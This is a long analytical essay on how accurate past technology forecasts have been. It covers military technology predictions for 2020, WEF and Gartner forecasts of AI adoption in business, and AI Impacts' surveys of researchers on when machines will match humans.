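After the Soviet Union collapsed, a number of American writers predicted how technology would change war, and several made their predictions for 2020. Few were asking Congress to fund the machines they described, so they had less reason than DARPA's planners to promise early results. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 of these predictions and asked army scientists to rate how true they had proved, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76.

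That is a much better record than Simon's predictions or the 1983 plan had. But the scientists judged whether a working system existed, not whether armies commonly used it. Researchers using other tests have mostly found far lower success rates for long-range forecasts.

### Five sources, 81 statements

Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Philip Perconti, its director, searched works published from 1990 to 2000 for specific predictions about 2020 and chose five sources. These were a novel by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer; a 1996 magazine article; a think-tank report by Michael Vickers from the same year; the findings of an army project called Army After Next; and a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution. Some of the Army After Next predictions were for 2025. O'Hanlon's book supplied the most predictions (33) and Peters's novel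 the fewest (12). After Kott and Perconti merged overlapping predictions, 81 remained.

They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air technology, and anything too secret to check in public sources. They also dropped statements too vague to judge, such as "growing role of information". Excluding these vague statements probably lowered the average, if anything, because they are easy to fulfil.

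Many of the remaining predictions were conditional. A writer might have said that a technology could be available by 2020 if research went well. Kott and Perconti rewrote such statements as plain assertions that the technology would be available, and they set aside O'Hanlon's long discussions of uncertainty. Their study therefore can't measure calibration, because a writer who gave a technology a 55% chance gets the same credit as one who was certain.

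### What counted as true

Defence departments rate how developed a technology is using technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1, for basic principles, to 9. At level 8, a complete system has passed its tests and demonstrations. At level 9, it has also worked in real missions. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as entirely true if a system in any technologically developed country had reached level 8, was on sale, or was in operational use, even experimentally.

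Kott and Perconti considered using adoption as the test but rejected it. Armies often wait to field a new technology until they need it, and nobody can observe its effect on war until a sizeable war breaks out. Forecasting adoption therefore partly means forecasting politics, and they wanted to judge only the technology. They decided against level 9 for the same reason, arguing that an army could rush a level-8 system into production if a war came.

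This rule makes sense for someone choosing which research to fund, but under it a single tested system in one country could make a prediction true. Two of the 81 statements explicitly say that something would be "widely used", one about mine-resistant vehicles and the other about battlefield computers. As written, the rule required only one system even for these, though the scientists may have expected more.

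The ten scientists were senior civilian employees of the US Army with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. Each worked alone and rated only the statements in fields they claimed to know. They made 637 ratings, nearly eight per statement, and could give partial credit. For example, a scientist might call a prediction half true if the forecaster had said a machine would do two things and it did only one, because armies no longer wanted the other.

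Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of taking an average, and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable raters and to clear published evidence. For example, eight scientists rated the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six gave it 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0. The average is 0.84, but the prevailing view is 1, meaning that the prediction was entirely true.

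### Scores by type of technology

Predictions about gathering and handling information did better than predictions about weapons and vehicles.

| Category | Statements | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons fired at targets in direct view | 9 | 0.50 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of view | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
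| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |

By Kott and Perconti's figures, the 38 statements in the three information categories averaged 0.87, and the 43 physical statements averaged 0.65. Thirty-six of the information statements were at least half true, compared with 30 of the physical ones. If both kinds were equally predictable, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. That calculation treats the statements as independent, but several of the command statements depend on the same battlefield networks, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

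Direct-fire weapons scored low partly because O'Hanlon and Peters contradicted each other. O'Hanlon predicted that neither lasers nor electromagnetic guns would be available as weapons on ground or air vehicles, while Peters predicted that aircraft would carry both. At most one of them could be right about each weapon, so the nine statements could not have averaged much above 0.78.

Kott and Perconti also report two higher figures: 81% if every statement that was at least half true is counted, and 89% if every statement that pointed to an active and advancing field of research is counted. The second test is very lenient, because it would count a forecast of a weapon that engineers have been improving for 30 years but have not finished.

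### What the command predictions described

The 16 statements behind the score of 0.81 for command and control are nearly all about collecting, sending and displaying information, so the score is weak evidence that forecasts of AI in military decisions were accurate. In one statement, the commander sees every enemy vehicle on a screen and clicks on an icon to see drone footage. Others describe a battlefield picture that refreshes about every 20 seconds, and helmets that show soldiers where the enemy is. The commander can also order an attack by clicking on a target. None describes software that compares courses of action and recommends one, a capability DARPA had wanted from its battle-management system in 1983.

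The predictions closest to AI agents are in other categories. Peters imagined a gun that would find a target and fire by itself, and other sources expected munitions that home in on tanks and sensors that recognise targets without help. The category averages don't show how accurate each of these predictions was.

A command system can also pass its tests and still perform worse than expected in a war. On a test range, engineers can show that a screen displays every vehicle the sensors have found, but not that the sensors will find every vehicle an enemy is trying to hide.

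### Why 76% is hard to interpret

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. By the late 1990s it was easy to predict that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield, since the story that opened DARPA's 1983 plan already had a computer running the radar. Kott and Perconti compare their result with a study of mental health care in which researchers sorted 18 scenarios in 1981 into nine that would happen and nine that would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would expect to get nine right and would get 13 or more about one time in twenty. The military study has no such baseline because nobody has estimated how many of its 81 statements an uninformed person would have got right.

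The study also leaves out technologies that arrived but that none of the five sources predicted, so a forecaster who made one safe prediction and missed everything else would score 100%. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps their most serious limitation, and note that failing to foresee an enemy's weapon can do as much damage as expecting one that never comes.

The scientists gave their ratings by 2018, before the forecast date of 2020. Rating early could only lower the scores of predictions that a system would appear, since it might still have arrived in 2019, and could only raise the scores of predictions that a system would not appear.

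It is also unclear whether the result applies to official schedules. The abstract of *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists several causes of over-optimism in US military programmes, including a "can-do" culture, rivalry between the services and managers who misrepresent prospects to win resources. A novelist and a magazine writer were under less pressure of this kind to be optimistic than programme managers are.

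Kott (2019) argues in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that the armed forces should make systematic forecasting a permanent activity. He thinks they should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology for the army's Future Combat System was decades away. Perhaps they should have, but forecasts that were 76% accurate would not have been enough to show this. A planner in 1999 could not have known which quarter of the predictions would fail, and the failures were concentrated in physical equipment, which a new generation of fighting vehicles depends on.

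Kott and Perconti returned to the subject in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College. They put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on how one defines an accurate forecast. That is true of the definitions they used in 2018, but the accuracy is much lower if forecasts are held to their predicted dates.

### Scoring the date

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as a success if the gap between the predicted year and the actual event was no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon, the time between the year it was made and the year it predicted. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon and succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded,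 but only 14% of longer ones did.

Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that robotic scout vehicles would appear in 2020. The date rule allows an error of 30% of the 24-year horizon, or about seven years, so the vehicles would have to appear between late 2012 and early 2027.

| First complete, tested vehicle | Kott and Perconti's rule | Fye and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | True | Failure, too early |
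| 2016 | True | Success |
| 2023 | False | Success |
| Never | False | Failure |

The rules differ mainly in how they score technologies that arrive early, which can explain much of the difference between 76% and 14%. Suppose 100 predictions were made in 1996 for 2020, and 76 came true at an even pace over the 24 years. Kott and Perconti's rule gives 76%. Only about 23 of the 76 arrive in the last seven years or so, so the date rule gives 23% if the other 24 technologies never arrive, and 47% if all of them do by early 2027. Several technologies on the real list were close to existing in the 1990s, so the true arrivals were probably earlier on average, which would lower the date score further.

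The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of forecasts. Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts from government, industry and research documents, on subjects from population to spaceflight. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) reports success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. Forecasts about technology succeeded 37% of the time. The 14% therefore looks unusually low even under the 30% rule. It also excludes forecasts of more than 20 years, which Fye and colleagues removed as outliers, while nearly all of the predictions that Kott and Perconti scored looked at least 20 years ahead.

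Mullins's 36% is therefore a fairer comparison with the 76% than the 14% is. It falls within the example's range of 23% to 47%, so the difference in rules could explain the entire gap between 36% and 76%, but the two sets of forecasts differ in too many ways to be sure.

The permitted error grows with the horizon, from three years either side for a ten-year forecast to nine years for a 30-year one, so her similar rates at every horizon don't mean that people can date events 30 years away as precisely as events ten years away. The difference would matter to an organisation that has to buy equipment or train staff by a given year.

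Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate about when. This fits the high score of the 1990s predictions, since most were expert judgements and the army scientists scored them mainly on whether the technology had appeared.

In Mullins's data, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and expert forecasts 16%. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the low figure may reflect that report more than the method. Some of its predictions were also odd. One was that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, although they had been using one, the bazooka, since 1942.

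### Computers as an easier subject

Forecasts from the 1960s were also more accurate for information technology than for other fields. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, including defence.

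Albright suggested that forecasts about computing and communications were more accurate because, by 1967, equipment in those fields had been getting more capable and cheaper for years, so forecasters could extend the trend. Kott and Perconti find the same pattern of accuracy in military forecasts but say that the reasons are far from obvious. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why from their data.

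If Albright is right, the advantage may not extend to forecasts of machine judgement. Simon's failed forecast about human work dates from 1965, only two years before Kahn and Wiener's book, and faster computers did not solve the vision problem for DARPA's land vehicle. A trend in speed or price helps forecasters most when a task requires only more speed. The accuracy of forecasts about AI therefore needs to be measured separately.

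### Scoring adoption

None of these tests specifically covers wide use, but William Halal's TechCast project does forecast adoption. The National Academies describe it as an online system that relies on volunteer experts' observations. Each forecast gives the year in which 30%, or a similar share, of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. According to Kott and Perconti, Halal reported in 2013 that forecasts ten years ahead had an average variance of +3/−1 years.

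An average error of three years or less over a decade would be impressive, but it is hard to reconcile with Fye and colleagues' finding that most forecasts over similar periods missed a three-year window. The figures may not be comparable, because a technology that never reaches the 30% level has no error in years, so the average may leave out the worst failures. Experts also seem to have used their own judgment to decide whether a technology had reached 30%, and the answer can depend on what they count. By late 2025, for example, AI use had passed 30% among US workers but not among US firms.

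### O'Hanlon's review of his own forecasts

O'Hanlon, whose book supplied many of the 81 statements, also graded his own forecasts. In the 1990s, advocates of a "revolution in military affairs" argued that many military technologies were starting to improve as fast as computers, and that the United States should shrink its existing forces to pay for new kinds. O'Hanlon doubted this and tested the claim one technology at a time.

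He divided military technology into 29 types, from sonar to armour. For each, he began with what physics allows, then read the research literature, and finally showed his estimates to experts, some of them at weapons laboratories. Some claims conflicted with physics. For instance, enthusiasts said that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, but light and radio waves hardly penetrate more than 100 to 200 metres of water. He chose a 20-year period because weapons take about that long to develop, so current laboratory work gives some idea of what armies will be able to field.

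He then graded the advance he expected in each technology between 2000 and 2020 as moderate, high or revolutionary. A moderate advance improves performance by a few percent to a few tens of percent. A high advance improves it by perhaps 50 to 100%. A revolutionary advance lets forces do important things that they could not attempt before. *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018) compares those grades with the ones he would give in hindsight.

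| Grade forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Same grade in 2018 | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | None |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 down to moderate, 1 up to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 up to high |

He concludes that events have generally borne out his cautious assessment. This seems right on his main point, since by his own grading only computer hardware, computer software and robotics had revolutionary advances. His forecasts for individual technologies were less accurate. He kept 19 of his 29 original grades, or 66%, and none of the eight technologies he had expected to make high advances ended up in that grade. Someone who had forecast moderate advances for every technology would have matched 24 of his 29 revised grades, or 83%.

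But that person would have been wrong about computers and robotics, which mattered more than most of the other 26 technologies put together. O'Hanlon was right about computer hardware and software and rated robotics one grade too low. The share of correct answers is a poor guide to a forecast's value when a few answers matter far more than the rest. Kott and Perconti's average has the same problem, because it counts a helmet camera as much as a swarm of armed drones.

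O'Hanlon names two main errors in his forecasts. He underestimated robotics partly because he had looked at technologies one by one, while small, cheap computers improved many kinds of machine at once. The wars after the attacks of September 2001 also gave US forces urgent reasons to buy and arm drones. He also failed to predict how vulnerable computers would make the forces that relied on them, which he thinks may be the most consequential development of the period. Kott and Perconti's method could not have penalised him for this second error, because he had omitted a prediction rather than made a wrong one.

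### From available to common

By about 2017 the US defence department had some 20,000 unmanned vehicles of various types, but O'Hanlon judged that drones and other robots served important but niche purposes and had generally not replaced earlier systems. Most of the army scientists who rated the statement about unmanned tanks, guns and mortars called it entirely true, although soldiers still crewed practically every tank in service. A planner who read that statement in 1999 as a forecast about the tank fleet would have been badly wrong.

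O'Hanlon (2018) repeated the exercise in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, keeping the 29 types and adding ten, among them AI with big data, quantum computing and offensive cyber operations. He thinks technological change may be faster and matter more than in the previous 20 years, and considers it "entirely possible" that the period will be more revolutionary. His reasons are the continuing progress of computers, which he thinks will probably extend to AI in important ways, and the resources that China and Russia can now put into military innovation.

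The forecast is cautiously worded and gives no probabilities, so nobody will be able to calculate a Brier score for it in 2040. O'Hanlon calls his three grades subjective and somewhat imprecise. Someone else could still grade the technologies in 2040, preferably before seeing his predictions.

The forecast covers technology that armed forces could deploy, but does not predict how many units will have it. O'Hanlon thinks inventions are partly foreseeable over 20 years, because one can see what scientists are working on now. He found it much harder to predict how militaries would use these inventions, since that also depends on the wars they fight, domestic politics and their own bureaucracies.

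## Dated business predictions by the World Economic Forum and Gartner

Business forecasters have been less cautious than O'Hanlon, and often predict how widely AI will actually be used by a given year, as a percentage. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, published a set of these forecasts for 2025. Gartner, which sells research to both buyers and makers of technology, publishes new ones every year.

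### What technology executives expected by 2025

In March 2015 one of the World Economic Forum's expert councils asked executives and specialists in information and communications technology when they expected each of 21 "tipping points" to occur. The Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) defines a tipping point as the moment when a technological shift reaches mainstream society. The council received 816 responses. Respondents chose a range of years, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answered "never".

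Two of the 21 predictions in the World Economic Forum's survey concerned AI in company decisions. About 75% of respondents expected AI to perform 30% of corporate audits by 2025, and 45% expected an AI machine to sit on a corporate board by then. The average expected years were 2025 for the audits and 2026 for the board. The Forum excluded "never" answers from these averages, so an event that many thought would never happen could still get an early date.

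The 45% is the share of respondents who chose a date within ten years, so it is not a probability either. If all 816 had put the chance at 45%, they would presumably all have chosen a later date, and the Forum would have reported 0%.

Although the report spoke of mainstream society, eight of its 21 tipping points were first cases, such as the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver. A first case takes only one organisation, whereas AI performing 30% of audits would require many audit firms to adopt it. Yet respondents considered the appointment of the first AI board member the least likely of the 21 events to happen by 2025. About 78% expected driverless cars to make up 10% of cars on US roads by then, but the share was still tiny. Respondents probably thought about whether a machine could do a director's job, rather than whether some company might give a machine the title.

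The audit forecast is hard to judge because the Forum named no source for the count and did not define what it would mean for AI to "perform" an audit. AI may have performed well over 30% of audits in 2025 if scanning a company's accounts for odd entries is enough, but the share was probably close to zero if the AI has to reach the auditor's opinion without an accountant. To support the forecast, the Forum cited an estimate that up to 47% of US jobs were highly likely to become computerised within 10 to 20 years, and a magazine article about IBM's Watson diagnosing lung cancer. Neither provides a basis for the 30% figure or the 2025 date.

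### An AI member of a board in Kazakhstan

An AI system joined a board of directors three months before the predicted deadline. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns large companies in oil and gas, mining, railways and energy. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists a system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a member since 26 September 2025. SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), calls it an independent member with voting rights, as does the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, an official account of the first meeting in which SKAI took part.

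It is less clear that SKAI can lawfully vote. The lawyer Ospanov (2025) points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that Kazakh company law allows only a natural person to be a director and forbids directors to delegate their duties. When the board votes by absentee ballot, someone would have to sign for SKAI, and a court might regard that as delegation. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund cited a law under which its only shareholder, the government, elects the board. Ospanov thinks this settles who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. He suggests that investors ask for written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in.

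The fund's more recent description is also more modest, listing SKAI as one of the board's eight members but not as one of its four independent directors. A draft Hong Kong listing document for Kazakhstan's state railway company, in the chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis" and does not mention a vote. Even with a full vote, SKAI could change a result only when the other seven members were almost evenly divided. In practice, it is probably an AI adviser with a director's title. The news agency Fergana asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt.

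International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, had already given an AI system a more limited, advisory role. The company created the post of board observer for Aiden Insight, which follows the directors' discussion and offers analysis and recommendations as they talk.

SKAI probably meets the Forum's wording, which required only an AI machine "on" a board, though a stricter judge could require a director whose vote is legally valid. The choice makes little difference to the score of a forecaster who had given the event a 45% chance, since their Brier score would be 0.30 if SKAI counts and 0.20 if it does not.

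We can infer little from either answer about how many boards will have AI members. Suppose 50,000 companies each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of appointing one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or more than 99%, but the expected number is only five companies, or 0.01% of the total. A forecaster could therefore be almost certain that some company will appoint an AI director and just as certain that AI directors will remain rare. SKAI's appointment needed the approval of a single shareholder, so it is weak evidence that the many shareholders of an ordinary listed company would want an AI director.

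### Two Gartner predictions that have expired

Gartner (2015) predicted that by 2018 more than three million workers worldwide would be supervised by a "robo-boss". It reasoned that companies increasingly judged workers by measurements of their output and by customers' ratings, which software can process faster than a human manager. In *Could your next boss be a robot?*, the Gartner analyst Karamouzis added that machines would examine such data dispassionately. Horses for Sources, a rival analysts' blog, immediately criticized the figure in *Why is Gartner spewing such irresponsible and unsubstantiated data about “robobosses”?*

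Whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as supervision, which Gartner did not define. Ride-hailing apps assign trips, collect passengers' ratings and can suspend drivers who score badly, which fits Gartner's reasoning well. The apps probably had more than three million drivers worldwide by 2018, so the prediction was right if this counts as supervision. If a robo-boss has to replace an office or shop manager, with the power to set and appraise people's work, the prediction almost certainly failed. Even if the forecast was correct, it described a rare arrangement, since three million people are only about 0.1% of the world's workers.

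The prediction about managers' work changed as Gartner repeated it. In October, Gartner (2019) told personnel executives that by 2024 automation would cover 69% of a manager's work, including approving expenses, reviewing a project's status and introducing new employees to their jobs. Three months later, Gartner (2020) applied the figure to managers' *routine* work in a headline, but wrote in the text below that AI and related technologies would replace almost 69% of "the manager's workload".

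These forecasts are very different. For a manager who works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them on routine tasks, automating 69% of the routine work would save about 14 hours, while automating 69% of the whole workload would save almost 28.

The forecast about the whole workload clearly failed. By the experts' estimate mentioned earlier, generative AI assisted in only 4% of US work hours even in 2025, and assisting with work is much less than replacing it. In January 2025, just after the deadline, Gartner (2025) still described removing "some challenging tasks" from managers as something organisations could do with automation.

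The forecast about routine work is harder to test because no regular survey measures how much of managers' routine work software has taken over. However, Gartner estimates that AI agents made 0% of day-to-day work decisions in 2024, and approving an expense claim is surely such a decision. Older software with fixed rules could have approved the claims instead, but Gartner had expected AI, virtual assistants and chatbots to drive the change. So this version probably failed too, though Gartner gave no probability to score.

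### Predictions due between 2026 and 2028

Gartner published four further predictions about AI agents between June 2025 and March 2026.

| Prediction | Due | Gartner's starting figure | What someone would have to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of enterprise applications include task-specific agents | End of 2026 | Under 5% in 2025 | Software products |
| Organisations cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | None | Projects |
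| Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | 2028 | 0% in 2024 | Decisions |
| At least 80% of governments use agents for routine decisions | 2028 | None | Governments |

In the announcements, Gartner gives no probabilities, does not explain how it arrived at the figures, and does not say who will measure the outcomes. It refers clients to longer reports, which may explain more.

The forecast about enterprise applications, the programs that organisations use for work such as payroll and sales, falls due in a few months. In June, Gartner (2025) expected 33% of these applications to include agents by 2028. In August, Gartner (2025) raised the share to 40% and brought the date forward to the end of 2026, without explaining the change. Perhaps the "task-specific" agents of August are a less demanding category than the "agentic AI" of June. The August announcement also gives the figure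 as "up to 40%", which would be true even if the share rose only to 6%.

The forecast is about what software companies sell, so a payroll program with an agent counts even if no customer switches the agent on. Surveys of firms measure actual use more directly. A count based on product brochures would also be too high, because software companies have a reason to call simpler products agents. Gartner itself warns about this "agent washing" and estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really do.

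Gartner expects organisations to cancel over 40% of agent projects because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate control of risks. Its analyst Anushree Verma thought most projects at the time were early experiments driven by hype. But Gartner did not specify whether it meant only projects under way in June 2025 or also those started later, before the end of 2027. Suppose organisations cancel 45 of 100 projects under way in June 2025, and 40 of 300 that they start later. The forecast would be true of the original projects, at 45%, but false of all projects, at 21% (85 out of 400).

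The 40% figure is plausible. In Gill's sample of expert systems, companies gave up about 20% of the surviving systems each year. At that rate, they would abandon 43% in the two and a half years between June 2025 and the end of 2027. Gill traced systems that companies had listed as working applications, and experiments are presumably easier to abandon, so 40% may even be too low for the projects under way in 2025. This comparison supports the forecast better than the poll Gartner published with it. In that poll, 61% of 3,412 webinar attendees said that their organisations had invested in agents, but Gartner did not report how many had cancelled a project. The attendees were also probably more interested in technology than most people.

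Gartner's prediction about day-to-day decisions most directly addresses the wide use of AI in business decisions, but it is the hardest to check because companies don't count their decisions. Suppose a company's staff make 50,000 small decisions a day, and it introduces an agent that sorts 9,000 incoming emails a day that nobody sorted before. The agent then makes 9,000 of the 59,000 decisions, or about 15%, which meets Gartner's threshold even though staff make as many decisions as before. Replacing older automatic software with an agent would also raise the share without taking any decisions away from people.

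Gartner made a similar forecast in 2015, when it predicted that by 2020 autonomous software agents "outside of human control" would take part in 5% of all economic transactions. It distinguished these agents from the trading programs of the time, which it thought people still controlled too closely. A transaction is not the same as a work decision, but it is difficult to see how agents could have taken part in 5% of all transactions in 2020 and made 0% of work decisions in 2024.

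Gartner (2026) did not define "government". If it means the 193 member states of the United Nations, about 155 of them would have to use agents for routine decisions by 2028. A country might count if a single tax office let an agent approve simple refunds. The survey that Gartner cites, of 138 people in government organisations, is little help because the published results do not include how many organisations used agents. They cover such things as obstacles to new technology, where 41% of respondents named disconnected strategies and 31% named old computer systems.

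Gartner also expects that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require a "human in the loop" for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. Gartner seems to mean that officials would keep authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, while agents would decide the rest. If an official had to approve every decision, the software would only be advising.

In an older forecast, Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028 people would use action models and autonomous agents to complete tasks in a third of their interactions with generative AI services. This would be easier to check than any of the other four forecasts because the companies that run these services could measure the share from their records, though they would have to agree on which interactions count and publish the results.

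### Gartner's business and its case for the figures

Gartner describes itself as a partner to both senior executives and technology providers. A bold forecast can help it with both, because executives may pay for advice on how to respond and technology companies can use the forecast to persuade customers. Tech Monitor reports that suppliers often use analysts' predictions to justify their product strategies. In August 2025, Gartner told the heads of software companies that they had three to six months to settle their plans for AI agents or risk falling behind competitors.

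Gartner's predictions don't always suit technology companies. Few sellers of agents would want their customers to hear that over 40% of projects will be canceled. But warnings can also help sell advice, and the same announcement advertised a Gartner report on how to avoid failure with agents.

Gartner's general record is hard to assess. Its research chief, Daryl Plummer, once claimed that 78% of its earlier predictions had been accurate, according to CMO's *Gartner’s 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond*. That is close to the 76% that Kott and Perconti found for military technology, but they published their scoring rules, while the CMO article gives none for Gartner's figure. Nucleus Research, a competitor, called on Gartner to report its record openly in *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, and claimed 94.2% accuracy for its own predictions. Because both companies graded themselves,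 the difference of 16 percentage points may reflect easier questions or more lenient scoring.

Gartner tracks computer sales, so its forecasts of them are easy to check. In early 2009 it predicted that the number of personal computers sold would fall more sharply than ever before, but later that year it reported the strongest growth in seven years. Nobody keeps similar statistics on the decisions that AI agents make, so forecasts about those decisions are harder to check.

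Gartner can reply that its predictions are meant for planning. Its analysts Plummer, Brethenoux and colleagues tell clients to use them that way in *Top Strategic Predictions for 2019 and Beyond*. In a standard notice on its website, Gartner describes its publications as opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact. The company also told Tech Monitor that its analysts' work goes through rigorous peer review. Some of the technology managers Tech Monitor interviewed found the predictions useful as background, or to support the case for a project. One, a Gartner subscriber for several years, thought they were never specific enough to a company's own starting point.

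For some plans, a rough figure is enough. Suppose a retailer can spend $100,000 now on rules for supervising agents, and would otherwise lose $1 million if its software suppliers add agents before it is ready. The rules are worth the money if the chance of that is above 10%, so it hardly matters whether agents will be in 25% of applications or 40%. A software company faces a harder choice if a $10 million redesign would bring in $15 million if customers want agents by the end of 2026, and nothing otherwise. It should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of that demand is above 67%. Gartner's 40% is a share of applications, not a probability, so the company can't compare it with that threshold.

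## What AI researchers have predicted in surveys

Unlike Gartner, which forecasts percentages of use without giving probabilities, AI researchers have estimated probabilities, but mostly for what machines will be able to do. The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's fourth round, from December 2024, in which respondents estimated a 50% chance that machines would surpass people at every task by 2042.

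### Who answered

AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses, all belonging to people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered.

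A low response rate can skew a survey's results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. For example, if the 10% who replied put the chance of some event at 50% on average, and the other 90% would have said 40%, the average for everyone invited would be 41%, nine points below the published figure.

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers, and 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), a later survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, reports that this group was the most eager to take part. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes in its review of such polls that the group also gave the earliest dates for advanced AI.

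AI Impacts avoids that problem by inviting everyone who published at the chosen venues, but other problems remain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the predicted dates too early. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. If those researchers expect faster progress, as the heads of their companies do, their absence makes the dates too late, and nobody knows which of the two effects is larger.

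In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the method, Grace argues that people underrate it because they misunderstand it, and suggests that her team's terse description of the 2022 survey may be partly to blame. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others published the 2023 survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* after peer review. Peer reviewers can check how a team collected and combined the answers, but not whether the surveyed researchers are right about 2042.

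### What the researchers were predicting

The surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 round, defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question asks respondents to "*think feasibility, not adoption*" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror.

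This is a very demanding standard. A machine that ran companies better than any executive but couldn't repair a boiler would fall short. So would one that could do everything, if it cost more than a person's wages. The forecast also depends on the question's assumption that no major disaster interrupts scientific work.

Müller and Bostrom's survey, available online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), used the same term for something easier, a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave that a 50% chance by 2040. AI Impacts' later survey gave 2042 for a much more capable machine, so the similar dates don't mean that researchers hardly changed their minds in the twelve years between the surveys.

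Whether artificial general intelligence already exists can depend on how it is defined. In a 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22% said that it already exists and another 24% expected it within two years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives the definition as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. This definition leaves out physical work and cost. The poll is small, but so many researchers would be unlikely to think that machines already do *every* task better and more cheaply than people.

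### The dates in each round

Each respondent to an AI Impacts survey gives three points on a curve, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points. It then averages these curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%, rather than simply taking the middle answer.

The year when the group's average estimate for HLMI reaches 50% can differ from the year when a typical researcher's estimate does. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later. The answers can also be combined in other ways. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with code that lets anyone try them.

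| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Not everyone answered every question. In 2023, for instance, 1,714 people gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's forecast date as 2059, a difference too small to matter here.

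The predicted date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably explains much of the 13-year shift. In 2023 the researchers also predicted earlier dates for many narrower milestones, so they seem to have revised their view of AI generally, not just their reading of one odd question.

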